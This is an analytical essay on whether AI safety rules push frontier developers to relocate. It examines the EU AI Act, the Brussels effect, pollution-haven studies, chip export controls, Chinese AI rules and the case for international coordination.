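OpenAI's behaviour suggests that threats to leave are a weak guide to what frontier developers do. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming rules. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that three years later, companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI had voluntarily aligned with parts of the EU's code of practice for AI. They did so to keep their access to the European market.

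Researchers are willing to move. Abiri notes that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had undergraduate degrees from China, and that a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience changed jobs within a year. Neither figure shows anyone leaving a country because of a safety rule, and the figure for top researchers predates most AI rules.

The clearest legal incentive to move training comes from copyright. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. But that law may not cover training outside the EU, as Lancieri and colleagues and *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) point out. A developer could therefore train abroad on material it could not use in Europe, then sell the model to Europeans. Google did something similar with Google Books, scanning the books in the United States, where it successfully argued that American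 law allowed the copying.

### Where a model is made and where it is sold

Moving worked for Google because which copyright law applied depended on where it copied the books. Moving would not have let Google avoid a rule on what it may offer European readers. Similarly, an AI developer can move to escape a country's rules on how models are developed there, but not its rules on what may be offered to users there.

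Lancieri and colleagues describe a company facing a new rule as having three options: comply, supply the market from abroad, or withdraw from the market. Let P be the yearly profit from selling in the country before any of these costs, C the cost of complying and M the yearly cost of working from somewhere else. Under a rule that applies only where a model is made, the options are worth

comply: P − C  move: P − M  withdraw: 0

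If the rule applies wherever the model is sold, moving is worth only P − M − C, which is always less than complying at home. Suppose P is $2 billion and M is $500 million:

| Yearly cost of complying | Rule applies where the model is made | Rule applies where the model is sold |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Comply | Comply |
| $800 million | Move | Comply |
| $2.5 billion | Move | Stop selling there |

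A country with a large market can make its rules on sales expensive before companies leave that market, but a rule on production fails once complying costs more than moving production elsewhere. Governments often respond to such moves by extending their laws. After a court ruled that Microsoft could withhold emails stored in Europe from the FBI, Congress changed the law in 2018 to require American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. Lancieri and colleagues think these extensions help explain why evasion is relatively rare, even among companies that sell digital products.

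The AI Act applies mainly to sales and use, so a developer could not escape it by moving from California to Singapore. A halt to development, like the one Senator Sanders proposed, would apply to production, so a developer would have a strong reason to move abroad unless other countries joined the halt or export controls prevented the move.

Rules on sales are also hard to enforce when the seller has no staff or assets in the country. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax. DeepSeek and Alibaba were among the providers that had released models without one. Some Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download, so blocking these companies' own services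 would not remove the models from Europe.

### The Brussels effect

Companies gain even less by moving if they apply European rules worldwide. The spread of EU standards beyond the EU is known as the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) describes two forms of it. In one, other governments copy EU law. In the other, companies follow EU law everywhere because that is cheaper than making a separate European version. Apple, for example, put USB-C sockets on iPhones worldwide after the EU required them.

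Some duties on frontier developers are hard to confine to Europe. If European law requires a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities, the results are just as informative about the same model in Brazil. Other duties are easy to confine, such as labels telling users they are talking to a machine. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article, notes that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by redesigning only their European services.

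The most widely cited evidence for the effect in AI is the Thomson Reuters Foundation's finding that 47% of companies that cite the AI Act are based outside the EU. Of the 2,973 companies the foundation studied, 13% had an AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205, cited the Act. Only about 96 of these were based outside the EU, or 3% of the sample. American companies made up 35% of the 96, and just over half of those American companies were in information technology.

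The 47% also depends on how many European companies were in the sample. If a fifth were from the EU, about 18% of EU companies cited the Act, compared with 4% of the others.

The figure also does not show that companies adopted European rules voluntarily. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the companies citing the Act have no legal obligation to follow it, but also that companies outside the EU face the same binding obligations. Some of the 96 may have to follow the Act because they have users in the EU. Others may follow it because their customers require it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) notes that the Act also reaches companies through contracts and procurement requirements.

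The pattern fits the prediction in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that large American technology companies would be especially likely to adopt the EU's standards. But citing a law takes little effort, and only 12.4% of all the companies studied require a human to review individual AI decisions. Nearly half of those that do have not worked out how to carry out the reviews.

Few governments have copied the Act. CEPA, an American think tank, reviewed other countries' plans and identified Peru as the exception, with similar drafts only in Canada and Brazil. South Korea borrowed the EU's language about risk but does not require outside audits, and its maximum fine is about €21,000, compared with at least €35 million in the EU. So there are countries with looser rules, as the relocation argument assumes.

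If the Brussels effect takes hold, it could raise the value of companies that already comply. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a global company that has met the strictest rules lobbies other countries to adopt them, which makes its compliance spending a barrier to new competitors. The experience with European law that Chen and colleagues studied would then be valuable outside Europe too.

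### What polluting industries did

Pollution rules provide the best evidence on how much regulation drives industries abroad, because economists have studied them for decades. The "pollution haven" hypothesis predicts that strict rules push dirty production to countries with looser ones. Early studies mostly found no effect, but later studies used better methods and found a small one.

Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in about 130 industries between 1977 and 1986. They identified a reason earlier studies had missed the pollution haven effect. When an industry's dirtiest factories leave a country, the average pollution cost of its remaining factories falls, so the industries that lost the most factories can look lightly regulated. To avoid this problem, they predicted each industry's costs from where in the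 United States dirty industries were located.

*U.S. Environmental Regulation and FDI* (Hanna) uses data from 1966 to 1999 to examine how American multinationals responded to a tightening of the Clean Air Act. Two other studies examine energy prices, which climate policies tend to raise. The OECD's *Foreign direct investment and energy prices* covers 3,364 listed manufacturers in 24 countries, and *The impact of energy prices on industrial investment location* (Saussay and Sato, 2024) uses data on takeovers around the world.

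| Study | Change in cost | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Levinson and Taylor | Pollution control costs 1% higher | Net imports up 0.4% from Mexico and 0.6% from Canada |
| Hanna | Stricter Clean Air Act rules | Regulated companies' foreign assets up 5.3%, foreign output up 9% |
| OECD | Energy prices 1% higher relative to China's | Foreign assets up 0.5% |
| Saussay and Sato | Energy price gap between two countries 10% wider | Cross-border acquisitions up 3.2% |

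These responses are modest. The increase in foreign assets that Hanna found equals about 0.6% of what multinationals owned at home in polluting industries. The OECD estimates that a carbon tax of $55 a tonne, imposed only in developed countries, would raise energy prices there by 20% and the foreign share of companies' assets by 2.6 percentage points, from an average of 27%. Hanna also found that heavily regulated companies did not shift disproportionately to developing countries, although one would expect them to if they were looking for the loosest rules.

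Averages can hide large differences between industries. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, Ederington, Levinson and Minier measured the mobility of 382 American industries by their transport costs, their spending on buildings and how closely their factories cluster together. A 10% rise in pollution costs increased net imports by about 0.4% for an industry in the least mobile fifth on all three measures, and by 3.2% for one in the most mobile fifth on all three. (The article's text mistakenly calls these changes decreases.) Spending on buildings explained most of the difference. The dirtiest industries also tended to be the least mobile, which helps explain why the average effect was so small.

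By these measures, frontier development is mobile in some respects but not in others. Sending a model abroad costs almost nothing, but training one requires enormous data centres. These tie a developer to a country less than a paper mill ties its owner, because a fast-growing developer keeps needing new ones. If it doubles its computing capacity every year, seven eighths of its capacity after three years will be new, and it can choose where to put each addition.

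Whether a developer moves also depends on how much a rule costs. Pollution control averaged about 1% of what American manufacturers spent on materials. If a transparency law cost Anthropic $20 million a year, that would be about 0.04% of its yearly computing commitments. The pollution studies give little reason to expect a developer to move over a cost that small. They don't show how developers would respond to a ban or a long pause, which would cost far more than any rule they cover.

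State laws may be easier to escape than national ones. *The impacts of environmental regulations on competitiveness* (2014) concludes that job losses from pollution rules are more likely within countries than across borders, because moving is easier within a country. A company can leave California for Texas without changing its currency or its employees' visas, but moving avoids a rule only if the rule depends on where the company operates.

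### What ties training to a place

Frontier training needs advanced chips. Lancieri and colleagues explain that Nvidia designs the leading ones and that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most chips of this type. Training also requires data centres, which need electricity, land and money. GlobalCapital's opinion article *Europe must bolster capital markets in response to US AI interventions* attributes Europe's shortage of data centres to high energy prices, lack of space and dependence on bank loans. American developers can also raise money by packaging data centre debt into bonds, a market that is only starting in Europe.

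These constraints make it hard to blame Europe's small share of frontier development on the AI Act. They also limit where an American developer could move, because a country with loose rules but little spare electricity cannot host a large training run.

The American government also controls where advanced chips go. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that, under guidance issued in May 2026, exporters need a licence to send them to any company that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese parent, even if the company operates elsewhere. Since January 2026, however, the government has considered some sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them, Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports.

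Chinese developers could still rent chips from data centres in other countries. The January rule already required applicants to list remote users linked to China, according to the text published by BIS, the bureau that issues the licences. A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it can no longer rent chips abroad at all, according to unnamed sources quoted by The Business Times (2026).

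These controls would make it very hard for an American developer to continue its work as a Chinese company. They would hinder a move to a friendly country much less, although the US government could extend them. Its June export controls on Anthropic showed that it can restrict foreigners' access to models as well as chips.

Abiri doubts that chip controls create a lasting advantage, and cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no harm to innovation and found that affected companies spent more on research. But chip companies' research spending is weak evidence of whether an AI developer can train a frontier model without the best chips. Moonshot's reported expectation is more relevant, even though the sources are anonymous.

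### What China requires

Supporters of the relocation argument mention China more than any other rival. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, although ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026) claims that Chinese companies operate under "no comparable burden at home". Developers must pass a security assessment and a content review before they release a model, and the government added further requirements in February 2024. Regulators held back Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for about six months while they assessed it.

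Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, reports that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks, once the paperwork was standardised, and that 346 services had registered by March 2025. These checks come before release, so they may delay a product without slowing the research behind it. They also focus heavily on content, so a Chinese developer may face stricter rules than an American one on what its chatbot says about politics, but looser rules on catastrophic risks.

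An American company is also unlikely to move to China to avoid safety rules. CERRE (2026), a European think tank, describes Chinese AI companies as effectively subordinated to the state's objectives. Google and Meta left China because they did not want to comply with some of its requirements.

But the frontier can shift to China even if no companies, money, staff or chips move there. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and a new rule delays it by eight months. The Chinese developer would then lead by two months. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so even a short delay could matter. This version of the argument is stronger because it requires only that rivals keep going, not that frontier development be mobile. It applies to rules that slow research or training, not to those that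 only require a developer to publish what it already does.

### When governments compete

A country that fears losing its developers may weaken its rules, and others may respond by weakening theirs. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore part of the cost. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched its incentives.

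How strong this pressure is depends on how much activity would move. Suppose two countries each host a developer that brings in $10 billion a year. A safety rule costs the host $2 billion a year and reduces the expected harm from its developer by $3 billion in each country. If one country adopts the rule alone and a share m of its developer's work moves to the other, its yearly gain in billions of dollars is

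3(1 − m) − 2 − 10m = 1 − 13m

A country gains from adopting the rule alone if less than about 8% of the work moves. If both countries adopt the rule, nobody gains by moving, and each country is $4 billion better off because each also benefits from the other's safer developer. In this example, relocation on the scale Hanna found would not deter a government from acting alone, but losing a tenth of the work would.

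Companies can also weaken safety without moving. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes a race in which each developer cuts its spending on safety to finish first. Drug companies also gain from releasing products early, but they rarely race this way. The most plausible explanation, according to the paper, is that regulation, liability and market pressure penalize them for failures. A rule that binds every competitor in a market can therefore stop a race even if no company would quit on its own.

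Formal models of AI regulation do not yet account well for its international effects. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), which uses game theory to study users, developers and regulators, leaves relocation and competition between regulatory blocs to future research. Any precise prediction of how many developers a rule would drive abroad is therefore a guess.

### Whether countries should coordinate

An international agreement would remove the reward for moving abroad and stop rivals from overtaking a developer while it runs tests. It could also save companies from building a different version of a model for each market. Countries have coordinated before, setting up international bodies to bring their competition policies closer together as conflicts between their authorities became costly.

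A common rule also has drawbacks. If it is badly designed, every country makes the same mistake. Crum prefers a system in which governments try different approaches and copy what works, since nobody yet knows the best way to regulate AI. Established companies may also lobby for a common standard that newcomers cannot afford to meet.

International agreement on safety rules may be hardest to reach when it is most needed. If ten countries pause development for a year, an eleventh that keeps going gains a year on all of them, so each country that joins increases the reward for staying out. In February 2025 China and all the EU's member states supported a joint statement on AI at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain declined to sign. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmented rules with occasional cooperation, probably within groups of friendly countries. An agreement between America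 and Europe could keep developers from playing one against the other, but a Chinese developer could still catch up.

Coordination between countries matters most for rules on production, such as a halt to training. It matters less for rules on sales, because a market like Europe can require a safety test for every model sold there without anyone else's consent.
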